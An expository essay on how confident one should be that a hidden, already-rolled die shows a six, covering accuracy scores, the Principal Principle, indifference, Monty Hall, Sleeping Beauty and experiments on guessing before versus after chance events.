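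These averages come from counting sixes among dice that may all have landed long ago, without assigning a probability to any particular die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that Williams and Pettigrew used Ramsey's idea to justify a family of accuracy scores that includes the Brier score. Their requirement, which plain distance fails, is that when someone gives every statement the same credence, the score must be best if that credence equals the proportion of statements that are true.

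But some circularity remains. Before anyone lifts the cups, Paul needs a reason to expect that about a sixth of the dice show sixes. Past rolls provide a reason if the hidden rolls resemble them, and a known chance of 1/6 provides one if chances should guide credences. Either way, he has to assume something the scoring rule does not supply. He also has to assume that nothing he knows sets this die apart from the rest.

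### Is the best credence the true one?

Paul could accept the arithmetic and still object that 1/6 cannot be the best credence. If accuracy is closeness to the truth, the ideal credence in a six is 1 when the die shows a six and 0 when it doesn't, so he knows for certain that 1/6 is not ideal.

While criticizing another philosopher's theory of chance, Eagle discusses a similar case, in which someone thinks the best credence in a claim is either 1 or 0 and has information that supports both possibilities equally. Eagle says their credence should arguably be 0.5, even though they know that 0.5 can't be the best one. By the same reasoning, Paul should average the two ideal credences, weighting 1 by 1/6 and 0 by 5/6, which gives 1/6. These weights again have to come from his evidence about the roll. The example doesn't prove that the number is 1/6, but it answers the objection by showing how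 a credence can be rational even when one knows it isn't ideal.

Paul can't follow the advice "have the credence that matches the truth" until he lifts the cup. He can follow "have a credence of 0 or 1", but only by guessing. Of the two guesses, 0 looks better, since its expected Brier penalty is only 1/36 higher than the penalty for 1/6, but its other consequences are worse. Someone with a credence of 0 would sell any number of the $6 tickets for a cent each. If the cup came off to reveal a six, they also couldn't conditionalize on seeing it, because they would have to divide a credence of 0 by another credence of 0. Lewis required reasonable initial credences to be above 0 for everything possible, because anyone who broke this rule would refuse to believe some propositions whatever the evidence.

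Another response is to deny that truth is the standard for credences. According to *Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle*, Alan Hájek holds that credences aim at chances in the way that full beliefs aim at truth. If the relevant chance is the one just before the roll, the ideal credence for a fair die is 1/6. But if it is the present chance, and Lewis is right that past events are no longer chancy, the ideal credence is 0 or 1. This response therefore depends on which chance a credence should aim at.

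In *A New Epistemic Utility Argument for the Principal Principle*, Pettigrew gave up an earlier argument that judged credences against chance. He went back to judging them against truth and considered the new argument superior. According to the 2013 post, an argument of this kind counts a credence as irrational if some alternative has a lower expected penalty on every chance function that might be the true one. If Paul is certain that the chance before the roll was 1/6, he has only that value to consider, and every credence except 1/6 fails the test. The calculation doesn't use his own credence in a six, so the gambler can't change the result by plugging in 0.9. If Paul used the possible present chances instead, one would favor a credence of 1 and the other a credence of 0, so every credence from 0 to 1 would pass.

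This improves on the table, but it still assumes that credence should follow chance. Someone who doesn't already see why chances should guide belief could reasonably ask why they should care about expected penalties calculated from chances.

### The package that may have arrived

If the chance of a past event is always 0 or 1, Paul knows that the present chance of a six isn't 1/6. If his credence of 1/6 were a belief that the chance is 1/6, he would be believing something he knows to be false. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, discusses the same difficulty using a delivery. Amy has a credence of 0.5 that her package was delivered. She knows that it either was or wasn't, so she knows that the chance is now 0 or 1. Lennertz agrees with other philosophers that her credence cannot be a belief that the chance is 50%.

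On the traditional view, the number describes how strongly Amy believes that the package came, and it is not part of what she believes. Lennertz argues instead that a credence is a thought about evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) argue for a version of this view in *Belief about Probability*. In one example, someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether the next coin will have two heads or two tails. The chance that the second coin lands heads is then 0 or 1, but for a person who knows only the procedure, the evidential probability is 1/2. On either view, Paul can be one-sixth confident of a six without being wrong about its chance.

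A second version of the package case is harder for the evidential view. A mathematician tells Amy that her package was delivered if and only if a certain mathematical statement is true, and she cannot work out whether it is. She knows that a perfect reasoner with her evidence would have a credence of 0 or 1 that the package was delivered. A credence near 0.5 still seems reasonable for her, though she should not believe that her evidence supports delivery to that degree. Lennertz replies that Amy can accept a middling probability as a guide to action without believing that it is correct. Paul doesn't need this reply, because even a perfect reasoner could not work out from what he knows which face the die shows.

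### A coin with an unknown bias

So far Paul has had a known chance to work from. If a friend had chosen a face and set the die down by hand, Paul might know of no relevant chance, yet someone could still ask him to price a ticket.

*Probability is in the Mind* uses the simpler example of a coin that you know is biased, though you don't know in which direction or by how much. You flip it and cover it with your hand. In the essay, a frequentist says the probability of heads is not 0.5, since that is the one value a biased coin cannot have. A Bayesian says it is 0.5, because nothing they know favors heads over tails. As with Carnap's loaded die, both can be right, since they mean different things by "probability".

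To see how the number arises, suppose that the chance of heads was either 0.7 or 0.3, and that your credence is divided equally between them. Your credence in heads is:

(0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.5.

You are certain that the chance of heads was not 0.5, but 0.5 is still the right credence given that you divided your credence equally between the two biases. The Principal Principle sets your credence in heads at 0.7 given one bias and 0.3 given the other, but it does not determine how much credence each bias deserves. Someone who thought that makers of trick coins prefer heads might give 0.6 credence to the bias toward heads and 0.4 to the bias toward tails, which would make their credence in heads 0.54.

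As with the two weather forecasters, the same evidence can change equal credences by different amounts. If you lift your hand and see heads, your credence that the coin is biased toward heads rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and your credence in heads on its next toss becomes (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3), or 0.58. If you were sure the coin was fair, your credence in heads on the next toss would still be 0.5.

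### Dividing up the possibilities

The equal weights come from the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Each of the six faces of the hand-placed die therefore gets a credence of 1/6.

However, it gives 1/2 when applied to the possibilities "six" and "not six". For a die, Paul has a good reason to prefer the first division. "Not six" includes five faces, and his evidence supports each of them exactly as much as it supports the six. Relabeling the faces would not change his evidence. But this reason depends on knowing something about dice. If he knew only that a colored token was under the cup, he could divide the possibilities into red and not red, or into red, blue, green and any number of other colors, and he would have no comparable reason to prefer one list.

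Continuous quantities cause a similar problem even when one knows the shape of the object. Suppose the die's edge is between 1 and 2 centimeters long. If all lengths in that range are equally likely, the probability that the edge is shorter than 1.5 centimeters is 1/2. But the die's volume is then between 1 and 8 cubic centimeters, and a die with a 1.5-centimeter edge has a volume of 3.375. If all volumes are equally likely, the probability that the edge is shorter than 1.5 centimeters is 2.375/7, or about 0.34. Neither length nor volume is obviously the right quantity to spread credence over. Lewis thought that reasonable initial credences might obey some carefully restricted principles of indifference, but he pointed out that one cannot obey too many of them at once and that it is hard to justify choosing some over others.

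Hawthorne, Landes, Wallmann and Williamson claimed that Lewis's Principal Principle entails the principle of indifference, so anyone who accepted the first would have to accept the second. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) rejects that claim.

Another argument for indifference appeals to caution. Credences of 1/6 guarantee a total Brier penalty of 5/6 across the six faces, while any other distribution gives a higher total if a face given less than 1/6 is up. So a person who wants to minimize the worst possible penalty should have equal credences. This does not settle how to divide the possibilities, since scoring only "six" and "not six" would favor 1/2. It is also bad advice when there is evidence. For a coin known to have a 0.7 chance of heads, the cautious credence is still 0.5, whereas the Principal Principle gives 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia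 of Philosophy reports an objection from Meacham that accuracy arguments for different principles rely on different decision rules, which may be incompatible. The cautious rule certainly conflicts with the Principal Principle unless something limits it to cases where no evidence favors any outcome.

### Credences without an exact value

Some evidence may not support an exact credence. Bayesian epistemologists do not all agree that credences must be precise, although the 2017 post says they do. Buchanan and Dogramaci allow that a person may have no precise credence that it will be raining in Paris in exactly 100 years, and that their evidence may not determine one. Philosophers often represent such a state with a set of credence functions. For the biased coin, the functions in the set might assign heads every value from 0.3 to 0.7.

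One reason to take imprecise credences seriously is how people compare ordinary events with games of chance. Someone may be unable to say whether rain in Paris on a given day is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. They may still be unable to say after one more red ball is added. A precise credence in rain could equal at most one of the two chances, so anyone who had one would have to consider rain more or less likely than at least one of the draws. Eagle makes a related point about past facts on which we have no evidence. Some of the advisers we could sensibly trust would be confident that a claim was true, and others would be confident that it was false, so choosing one of them would mean pretending to have evidence that we lack. A defender of imprecise credences can make the same objection to settling on exactly 0.5.

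Imprecise credences have drawbacks. Someone whose credence in heads runs from 0.3 to 0.7 might decline to pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and then decline the same offer on tails. Together, the two tickets would have cost 80 cents and paid $1 for certain. The person could avoid this by considering both offers together, but only if they knew the second was coming. Imprecise credences can also prevent learning. If the set of opinions representing someone's view includes every possible opinion about the coin's bias, it includes some that no finite number of tosses would shift much, so the range never narrows.

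A defender of precise credences can also explain why the biased coin feels different from the fair one. The credences about repeated tosses differ, 0.58 against 0.5, so the first credence need not be vague. This reply is less convincing for rain in Paris, where it is unclear which chances to average or how to weight them.

The covered die is an easier case. If Paul knows that the chance before the roll was 1/6, every credence function that obeys the Principal Principle assigns 1/6, so a set of these functions does too. If he knows only that the chance was between 0.16 and 0.17, his credence should be in that range, and he may have no reason to be more exact.

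## Partial evidence: when someone looks under the cup and speaks

Paul's credence of 1/6 is right only while he has no news about the result. Once someone else looks under the cup, two people at the same table can rationally have different credences in a six.

In an example from *"No such thing as probability" in the Law?* (2013), a blog post on legal reasoning, Naomi rolls a die and sees the result, but her friend does not. Naomi is certain whether the die shows a six. Her friend's credence in a six stays at 1/6 until someone reliable tells him the number is even. It then rises to 1/3, as Paul's would. If the die shows a six, Naomi's credence is more accurate, but her friend's still fits his evidence.

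Naomi knows everything her friend knows and more, so he should adopt her credence if she tells him what it is, while she has no reason to move toward his. He should also be careful about betting with her. After hearing "even", he considers $2 a fair price for a ticket that pays $6 on a six. But if Naomi is eager to buy it from him at that price, her eagerness is evidence of a six.

### Two rules for speaking

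The move to 1/3 depends on an assumption about how the speaker chose her words. Suppose Naomi makes the report herself. If she decided before looking to say whether the number was odd or even, she would have said "even" for a two, a four or a six, and 1/3 is correct. But perhaps she would have shouted "six!" if she had seen one, and mentioned odd or even only for other numbers. In that case "even" is still true, but it implies a two or a four, so her friend's credence in a six should drop to 0.

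Bayes' theorem takes the speaker's rule into account through the probability that she would make the statement if the die showed a six.

Suppose Naomi looks under Paul's cup. He asks, "Is it a one?", and she truthfully says no. She would certainly say no if the die showed a six, and she would say no for five of the six faces. Paul's new credence in a six is therefore (1 × 1/6) / (5/6), or 1/5. His credences in two, three, four and five also rise to 1/5.

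Now suppose Paul asks nothing, but knows that Naomi always names at random a face from one to five that is not showing. She says, "It isn't a one." If the die shows a six, she had five faces to choose from, so the probability that she would name one was 1/5. If it shows a two, she had only four, so the probability was 1/4, and the same goes for three, four and five. If it shows a one, she could not have named it. So:

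C(names one) = (1/6 × 1/5) + 4 × (1/6 × 1/4) = 1/5

C(six | names one) = (1/6 × 1/5) / (1/5) = 1/6

C(two | names one) = (1/6 × 1/4) / (1/5) = 5/24.

The credence in a six stays at 1/6, while the credence in each face from two to five rises to 5/24. Counting cases among 600 covered dice, 100 showing each face, gives the same results.

| Face showing | Dice | Naomi answers no to "Is it a one?" | Naomi names one as a face not showing |
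| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Two, three, four or five | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Six | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 600 | 500 | 120 |
| Share of sixes | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/6 |

Paul can also see in advance that naming a face can't change his credence in a six. He knows that Naomi will rule out some face from one to five, and the rule treats those five faces alike. If hearing "one" raised his credence in a six, so would hearing any of the others. He would then know beforehand that his credence was going to rise, and would have reason to raise it before she spoke. If he instead asks whether the roll was a one, he can't know beforehand that his credence in a six will rise, because the answer could be yes, which would reduce it to 0.

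In both cases Paul learns that the die does not show a one, so he gets the wrong answer in the second case if he conditionalizes on that fact alone. He also needs to consider how he learned it. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) cites Miriam Schoenfield's proposal that when the things a person might learn are not mutually exclusive, they should conditionalize on "I learn that E" instead of on E. If the die shows a four, for example, "it isn't a one" and "it isn't a two" are both true, but Naomi can name only one face.

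Often the listener doesn't know the rule. Suppose Paul thinks Naomi was equally likely to have planned to report whether the die showed a one or to have named a face at random. Hearing "It isn't a one" should make him think the first more likely, because the first plan produces that statement five times in six and the second only once in five. His credence in a six becomes 6/31, or about 0.19.

### The Monty Hall problem

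The best-known puzzle of this kind is the Monty Hall problem, named after an American game-show host. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host knows where the car is and must open a different door with a goat behind it, choosing at random if both of the other doors hide goats. He opens door 3 and offers the contestant a switch to door 2. Many people wrongly think the two closed doors are now equally likely to hide the car.

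If the car is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 with probability 1/2. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 3, he can't. The probability that he opens door 3 is therefore (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1), or 1/2. The contestant's credence in door 1 is (1/6) / (1/2), which is still 1/3, and the credence in door 2 is (1/3) / (1/2), or 2/3, so the contestant should switch.

Door 1 corresponds to the six in Naomi's naming game, since the host will never open it. The answer changes if the host has forgotten where the car is, opens one of the other two doors at random, and happens to reveal a goat. He would have opened door 3 with probability 1/2 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so the credence for each is now 1/2 and there is no reason to switch. The credence for each is also 1/2 if the host knows where the car is but opens door 3 whenever he can.

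The car stays in the same place throughout. If it is behind door 2, the host has a credence of 1 that it is there and the contestant has a credence of 2/3. A viewer who tunes in late and doesn't know which door the contestant picked has a credence of 1/2. All three credences are rational. People who always switch win about two games in three, but telling the contestant that the probability is really 1 or 0 wouldn't help them decide whether to switch.

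### Sleeping Beauty

Almost everyone accepts the answer to the Monty Hall problem once the host's rule is clear, but philosophers still disagree about the Sleeping Beauty problem, even though its rules are clear from the start.

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that makes her forget the Monday waking. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, she can't see the coin and doesn't know what day it is. What should her credence in heads be?

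The argument for 1/2 is the same as the argument that Paul should keep his 1/6 after the die lands. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, she knew she would wake up, and nobody has told her anything about the coin. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, argued for 1/3 by comparing, in pairs, the three possibilities when she wakes: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday.

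1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails. Monday and Tuesday would feel exactly the same to her, so she should consider them equally likely. So "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" should have equal credence before she learns it.
2. The researchers have to wake her on Monday in any case, so they could wait until Monday evening to toss the coin, and this should make no difference to her credence. Suppose they do wait, and she learns that it is Monday. Her credence in heads should then be 1/2, because it concerns a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. So "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" should also have equal credence before she learns it.
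3. The three credences are therefore equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/3.

The long-run frequencies agree. In 1,000 runs of the experiment with 500 heads, Beauty wakes 1,500 times, and 500 of those wakings follow heads.

Elga accepted that Beauty learns nothing on waking that rules out any way the world might be, but he thought the date becomes relevant to the coin. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. Her credence that it is Monday is 2/3, so her overall credence in heads is the weighted average, 1/3. He found it surprising that a perfectly rational person could change her mind without new information or a lapse in reasoning.

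David Lewis replied in 2001 that only new relevant evidence should change a credence, and that waking up gives Beauty none. Her credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2, and she divides the rest equally between the two tails possibilities, giving each 1/4. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out "tails and Tuesday", and her credence in heads rises to (1/2) / (3/4), or 2/3.

### Whether the date is admissible evidence

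Lewis's result of 2/3 is hard to accept if the researchers toss the coin on Monday evening. Beauty would know that the coin had a 1/2 chance of heads, but would still be more confident of heads than tails. This seems to violate Lewis's own Principal Principle, which *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty* describes as the basis of Elga's argument.

Lewis answered that the principle does not apply because the news that it is Monday is inadmissible. Beauty learns from it that she is not already in the future, at the Tuesday awakening that happens only if the coin lands tails. The news is therefore evidence about the outcome of the toss but not about the chance of that outcome. It is odd for inadmissible evidence because it contains no record of the toss and is available from any calendar.

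But "thirders", who favor 1/3, have a similar problem earlier. They say that when Beauty wakes on Monday, before anyone has tossed the coin, her credence should be 1/3 in an outcome with a chance of 1/2, so they have to say that her evidence on waking is inadmissible. "Double halfers" avoid both problems by keeping her credence at 1/2 throughout, but they have to give up ordinary conditionalization on the news that it is Monday.

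| Position | Credence in heads on waking | After learning that it is Monday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Michael Titelbaum devised a variant that poses a problem for double halfers. The researchers toss a coin on Monday and another on Tuesday, but the Tuesday toss has no effect on Beauty. If, when she wakes, she gives 1/2 to "heads and Monday" and 1/4 to Tuesday, her credence that today's coin will land heads is 1/2 + (1/4 × 1/2), or 5/8, even though both coins are fair. A thirder gets 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2), or 1/2.

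Ackermans (2025) argues in *A double-halfer embarrassment* that double halfers must treat Beauty's evidence as admissible for Monday's toss but inadmissible for today's. Evidence can be admissible for one outcome and not for a different one, as when Naomi names a face at random and her words affect the credence in a two but not in a six. But if Beauty wakes on Monday, today's toss and Monday's toss are the same event, so the double halfer's credence depends on how she describes the toss.

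Philosophers also disagree about how Beauty gets her evidence. In another of Titelbaum's variants, her room has red paper on the wall on one day and blue on the other, in an order chosen at random. She wakes and sees red. If her evidence is that she sees red at some point in the experiment, its probability is 1/2 given heads and 1 given tails, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3. *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty* objects that she has learned something more like "a random procedure showed me a red day", which is equally likely given heads or tails and leaves her credence at 1/2. A thirder can reply that no procedure selected one of her wakings, since she wakes on both days if the coin lands tails.

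### The debate in 2025 and 2026

According to Ackermans, most published positions are still thirder, but new defenses of both answers continue to appear. Zhang (2026) defends 1/2 in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* and attacks the second step of Elga's argument. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday evening, then when Beauty learns that it is Monday, she also learns that the coin has not been tossed yet. If they toss it on Sunday, she gets no such information. Zhang concludes that the two versions can require different credences.

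This objection depends on a difference between tossed and untossed coins that, as with Paul's die, shouldn't matter to someone with no evidence about the result. Learning the date may be evidence about the result, as Lewis thought, but it rules out "tails and Tuesday" no matter when the researchers toss the coin.

Zhang also compares thirders to the eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert, who gave the wrong probability for getting at least one head in two tosses. He reasoned that the game ends if the first toss is heads, so there are three possible outcomes (heads, tails-heads and tails-tails), and he gave each a probability of 1/3. In fact, the first has a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. But tails-heads and tails-tails can't both happen in one game, whereas Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday if the coin lands tails. The comparison works only for someone who already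 thinks she should split a fixed probability of 1/2 between those two awakenings.

*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends 1/3 as Beauty's credence in heads by imagining an outsider, Prince Probability, whose credence in heads is 1/2 until he enters the lab and finds her awake. If he was equally likely to visit on either day, the probability that he would find her awake was 1/2 given heads and 1 given tails. His credence in heads should therefore drop to 1/3, and the paper concludes that Beauty's should too. A halfer can answer that the prince might have found Beauty asleep and so learned that the coin had landed heads, whereas she could never have observed that she was asleep.

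Ackermans tries to answer this kind of objection by giving Beauty a lucid dream on both mornings, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she has no new evidence about the coin, so her credence in heads is 1/2. She also doesn't know whether it is Monday or Tuesday. If she considers them equally likely, she gives each combination of day and result a credence of 1/4. When the researchers then wake her, she can rule out "heads and Tuesday", because she would have slept on, and her credence in each of the other three combinations rises to 1/3. Even if she doesn't consider the days equally likely, her credence in heads must fall below 1/2 as long as she thought "heads and Tuesday" was possible.

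Halfers could say that a Beauty who dreams is in a different situation from one who doesn't. Ackermans replies that the dream is not evidence about the coin, so both have the same relevant evidence and should have the same credence. This reply assumes that a person's evidence alone determines which credences are rational.

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, rejects this assumption. He agrees that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads to degree 1/3, but he thinks that beliefs should also answer to earlier beliefs. On Sunday, Beauty can ask which credence in heads she should plan to wake up with if she wants it to be as accurate as possible. Call that credence q. Under the Brier score, the best plan depends on how she counts the two tails wakings:

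Adding their penalties: ½(1 − q)² + ½(2q²), which is lowest at q = 1/3.

Averaging their penalties: ½(1 − q)² + ½q², which is lowest at q = 1/2.

Kierland and Monton published this result in 2005, and *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* extends it to every scoring rule under which people always expect their own credences to do best. Schwarz argues for averaging the penalties rather than adding them. In his example, a machine will teleport a sleeping man, Fred, to one moon if a coin lands heads and create a copy of him on each of two moons if it lands tails. Adding the penalties would require Fred to wake up with a credence of 2/3 in tails, without any evidence for it, only because tails would result in more copies of him.

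Ackermans objects that averaging makes Beauty's credence depend on details that shouldn't matter. In Schwarz's version of the story, the drug erases her memory only if the coin lands tails. In Lewis's version, it erases her Monday memories either way, and averaging recommends 1/3. In Elga's, it also erases her memory of waking on Tuesday, and averaging recommends 3/7. These versions differ only in what she will remember on Wednesday. Ackermans shows how to revise the rule so that it gives 1/2 in all three, but argues that taking the revised rule seriously leads to a different answer.

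Betting doesn't settle the question either. Suppose that at each waking Beauty buys a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. She buys one ticket on heads and two on tails, so she breaks even on average at a price of 33 cents. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) argues for 1/3 from the growth of her wealth over repeated bets. But halfers can say the price is low because she loses twice on tails, rather than because tails is more likely. Schwarz also describes a pair of bets that guarantees a thirder a loss. On Sunday she accepts a bet that wins $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails. On Monday, with her credence in heads down to 1/3, she accepts one that loses $9 on heads and wins $6 on tails. Together the bets lose her $1 whichever way the coin landed. Making the second offer only on Monday would reveal the day, so Schwarz gives a more complicated version in which she gets the same offer at every waking.

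In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz says that 1/2 is the more plausible answer if rationality includes rules for how beliefs should change over time, and that 1/3 follows if it doesn't. His diagnosis seems right to the extent that most arguments for 1/3 start from what Beauty's evidence supports when she wakes, while the standard argument for 1/2 starts from what she believed on Sunday. For Paul's die, both approaches give 1/6.

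### Infinitely many dice

Pruss (2014), in *Yet yet another probability paradox*, describes a case in which you learn something that seems irrelevant to how your die landed, yet makes it hard to keep a credence of 1/6 that it landed six. You are one of infinitely many people, and there are infinitely many fair dice, as many as there are whole numbers. Each person has one die but doesn't know which. Someone rolls all the dice at once, and your credence that yours landed six is 1/6. You then see a list of exactly which dice landed six. As expected, infinitely many are on the list and infinitely many are not.

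The list doesn't help you find your die, so it seems your credence that it landed six should stay at 1/6. Your die landed six if and only if it is on the list, so your credence that it belongs to that particular set of dice should also be 1/6. Pruss argues that if learning the results is irrelevant to which die is yours, you should have had the same credence about that set before you knew its members had landed six. But at that stage nothing distinguished that set from the set of remaining dice. Both are infinite, the dice have no natural order, and you could pair off the members of the two sets one to one. So you should have had a credence of 1/6 in each. Your die must be in one set or the other, so the two credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1/3. Pruss concludes that when you see the list, your credence in a six must either change or stop having a definite value.

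The puzzle disappears with finitely many dice. If 97 of 600 dice are on the list, your credence that yours is one of them should be 97/600, both before and after you learn what the list means. The other 503 dice form a larger set, so you have no reason to treat the two sets alike. With infinitely many dice, counting the members of each set no longer shows that one is larger.

A commenter on the post suggested going back to proportions. If you put the dice in some order and calculate the share of sixes among the first ten, the first hundred and so on, that share approaches 1/6 with probability 1. On this view, the disclosure is relevant after all, because you learn from it what share of the dice the set makes up. Until you learn that a given infinite set contains the sixes, you have no idea how likely your die is to be in it. Once you do, your credence should be 1/6.

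This reply works only if the order has nothing to do with the results. Someone who knew the results could list a six, then another face, then a six, and so on, making the share of sixes approach 1/2. The reply also needs a reason to treat your die as a typical member of the sequence. You can't get one by giving every die the same credence of being yours, since infinitely many equal credences add up to 0 if each is 0 and to more than 1 if each is positive.

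The problem can arise even if you know which die is yours. Pruss points out that you could instead be ignorant of some other feature unique to it, such as the results of an endless series of earlier rolls. A list of those features for all the dice that landed six would raise the same problem. The paradox does require infinitely many dice and the assumption that you should treat any two infinite sets of them alike if you can pair off their members.

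## Experiments on betting before and after the roll

If the rational credence in a six is 1/6 both before a roll and while the rolled die is hidden under the cup, a bet on a six is worth the same at either time. Since 1970, psychologists have tested whether people treat the two bets alike. Often they don't, but the preferred bet varies between experiments.

The results also depend on whether researchers measure the probability people state for a six, their confidence in a guess, or their choice of when to guess. Someone who says the probability is 1/6 both before and after the roll may still want to guess before it, just as someone may pick one of two equally good lottery tickets because it has their birthday on it.

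### Guessing before the event

Rothbart and Snyder (1970) had people roll a die and bet on the result. One group bet before rolling, and the other bet after rolling but before seeing the die. *Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991) reports that the first group expressed more confidence in their guesses and bet significantly more money on them, though neither measure is a stated probability.

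Brun and Teigen (1990), in *Prediction and postdiction preferences in guessing*, found in three studies that most people would rather guess the result of a die toss, the sex of a child or the winner of a match before the event than after it. This preference did not depend on the consequences of the guess or on how long people would have to wait for the answer. Most people also said that predictions were more exciting, and that a wrong guess was more uncomfortable if the event had already happened. These preferences and feelings are compatible with thinking a boy is as likely after the birth as before it.

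Heath and Tversky found a similar preference with stock prices. They offered 184 people a choice of two $5 bets on a stock picked at random from the Wall Street Journal. People could guess whether the stock would go up or down tomorrow, or guess whether it had gone up or down yesterday without checking the paper. Sixty-seven percent chose to bet on tomorrow's price. A random tenth of the participants played for real money.

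### Real dice and imagined dice

Harris, Rowley and colleagues (2011) note in *Agency Affects Adults’, But Not Children’s, Guessing Preferences* that most of the early evidence came from people who only imagined the event. In *Guessing Chance Events*, Rowley, McColgan and colleagues tested both imagined and real events. They first asked 71 undergraduates and 28 older adults to read an illustrated description of a game and imagine throwing a die that fell out of sight. Both groups preferred to guess before the throw.

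With a real die, the preference reversed. Sixty-four children, most aged six to eight, shook a die in a cup and turned the cup over. Each child practiced guessing before the throw and after it, then chose when to guess in a final game. Most chose to guess after the throw. Another 51 children, aged about five and six, had the same preference whether they or the experimenter threw the die. Two groups of teenagers, of 46 and 93, and 17 adult college students also preferred to guess after the throw. In some of these experiments, the main analysis left out anyone who had guessed right in only one of the two practice games, because that might have swayed their choice. Including them gave the same pattern.

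The published paper, *Guessing imagined and live chance events* by Robinson, Pendle and colleagues (2009), adds a comparison among 82 seventeen-year-olds. A preference for guessing after the throw was more common with a live die than with an imagined one. Robinson and colleagues suggest that adults are bad at imagining how they would feel, and that the outcome may seem less ambiguous once a real die has landed. According to Harris and colleagues, adults in the live games tended to say they felt uneasy guessing an outcome that did not exist yet.

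The evidence that people over 18 reverse their preference comes from only 17 participants. The contrast between real and imagined dice also doesn't explain every result, since Rothbart and Snyder's subjects rolled real dice and still bet more before the roll. But each of them bet at only one of the two times and chose how much to stake, whereas the later participants had tried both times and chose when to guess.

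### Control, excitement and blame

Rothbart and Snyder attributed their result to magical thinking. People may feel that they can influence a die before they roll it but not after it has landed. Someone who really believed this would have a credence above 1/6 in her own guess before the roll, and her mistake would be about the unrolled die, not the covered one. But Brun and Teigen found that people still preferred to guess beforehand when someone else threw the die or when the question was the sex of a child, so they thought a feeling of control could explain only part of the preference. In *Click‘n’Roll*, Filippin and Crosetto (2016) report no evidence of an illusion of control.

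The excitement explanation fits what Brun and Teigen's subjects said about predictions. But a real die should be at least as exciting as an imaginary one, yet most people in the 2009 experiments gave up the supposedly more exciting guess when the die was real.

Heath and Tversky's competence hypothesis holds that, at the same judged probability, people prefer to bet where they feel knowledgeable, and that this feeling depends on what they know compared with what they could know. Nobody can know the result of a roll beforehand, but somebody could know it afterward, so the same ignorance then feels like a shortcoming. Heath and Tversky attributed the preference to credit and blame, since people who guess from ignorance get little credit for being right and may look foolish if they are wrong. A guess about a covered die may also be wrong already, while a prediction cannot be wrong until the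 die is rolled.

Their main evidence comes from bets on knowledge. In one experiment, 12 students who knew about politics and 11 who knew about football ranked sets of three bets: one on their strong subject, one on their weak subject, and a lottery. The bets in each set had the same probability of winning by the student's own estimates. On average, the students ranked their strong subject first, the lottery second and their weak subject last. If they had simply disliked vague probabilities, they should have ranked the lottery first, since its probability was the only exact one.

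In *Known, Unknown, and Unknowable Uncertainties*, Chow and Sarin (2002) propose that missing information makes a bet less attractive, especially when someone else has it. They found that bets in which nobody could have the missing information fell between bets with known probabilities and bets with unknown ones in attractiveness. This may be one reason why people were more reluctant to bet on yesterday's stock price, which any newspaper reader could know, than on a die that nobody had seen.

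The live dice experiments don't fit the competence hypothesis, because people of all ages preferred to guess after the roll, when the result could already be known. Harris and colleagues suspected that adults fear blame only for results they caused themselves. They gave people a pot of five pens that looked identical but had different colors of ink. Someone picked a pen and drew a circle behind a screen, and participants who guessed the color won a chocolate, or a sticker if they were children. Participants practiced guessing both before anyone picked a pen and after the circle was drawn, then chose between the two.

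| Participants | Who picked the pen | Who drew the circle | Chose to guess before | Chose to guess after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | Participant | Participant | 79 | 45 |
| Adults | Experimenter | Experimenter | 27 | 38 |
| Adults | Experimenter | Participant | 13 | 16 |
| Children, mostly 5 and 6 | Participant | Participant | 7 | 16 |
| Children, mostly 5 and 6 | Experimenter | Experimenter | 5 | 24 |

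Adults who picked their own pen mostly wanted to guess first. When the experimenter did everything, 58% wanted to guess afterward. That split, 38 to 27, could easily arise by chance (p = 0.22), although the paper's abstract presents it as a preference for guessing late. Judging by the third row, picking the pen may have mattered more than drawing the circle, but with only 29 people the difference from the first row was not quite significant.

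Harris and colleagues conclude that adults feel open to blame when they are responsible for an outcome and then guess it wrong. They inferred this from people's choices and did not measure how responsible or ignorant people felt. They also need to explain why people who threw a real die themselves still preferred to guess afterward. They argue that a person consciously chooses a pen, and that this choice obviously settles the color, whereas nobody chooses how a die lands.

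### Why children guess late

Children preferred to guess afterward, no matter who picked the pen. *Imagining what might be*, by Beck, McColgan and colleagues, proposes that once an object is in place, a child pictures it somewhere and mistakes the picture for knowledge. In the paper's experiment, five- and six-year-olds who knew what the object was preferred to guess its location after someone had hidden it rather than before. They showed no such preference when they knew only that it was "something", which is harder to picture.

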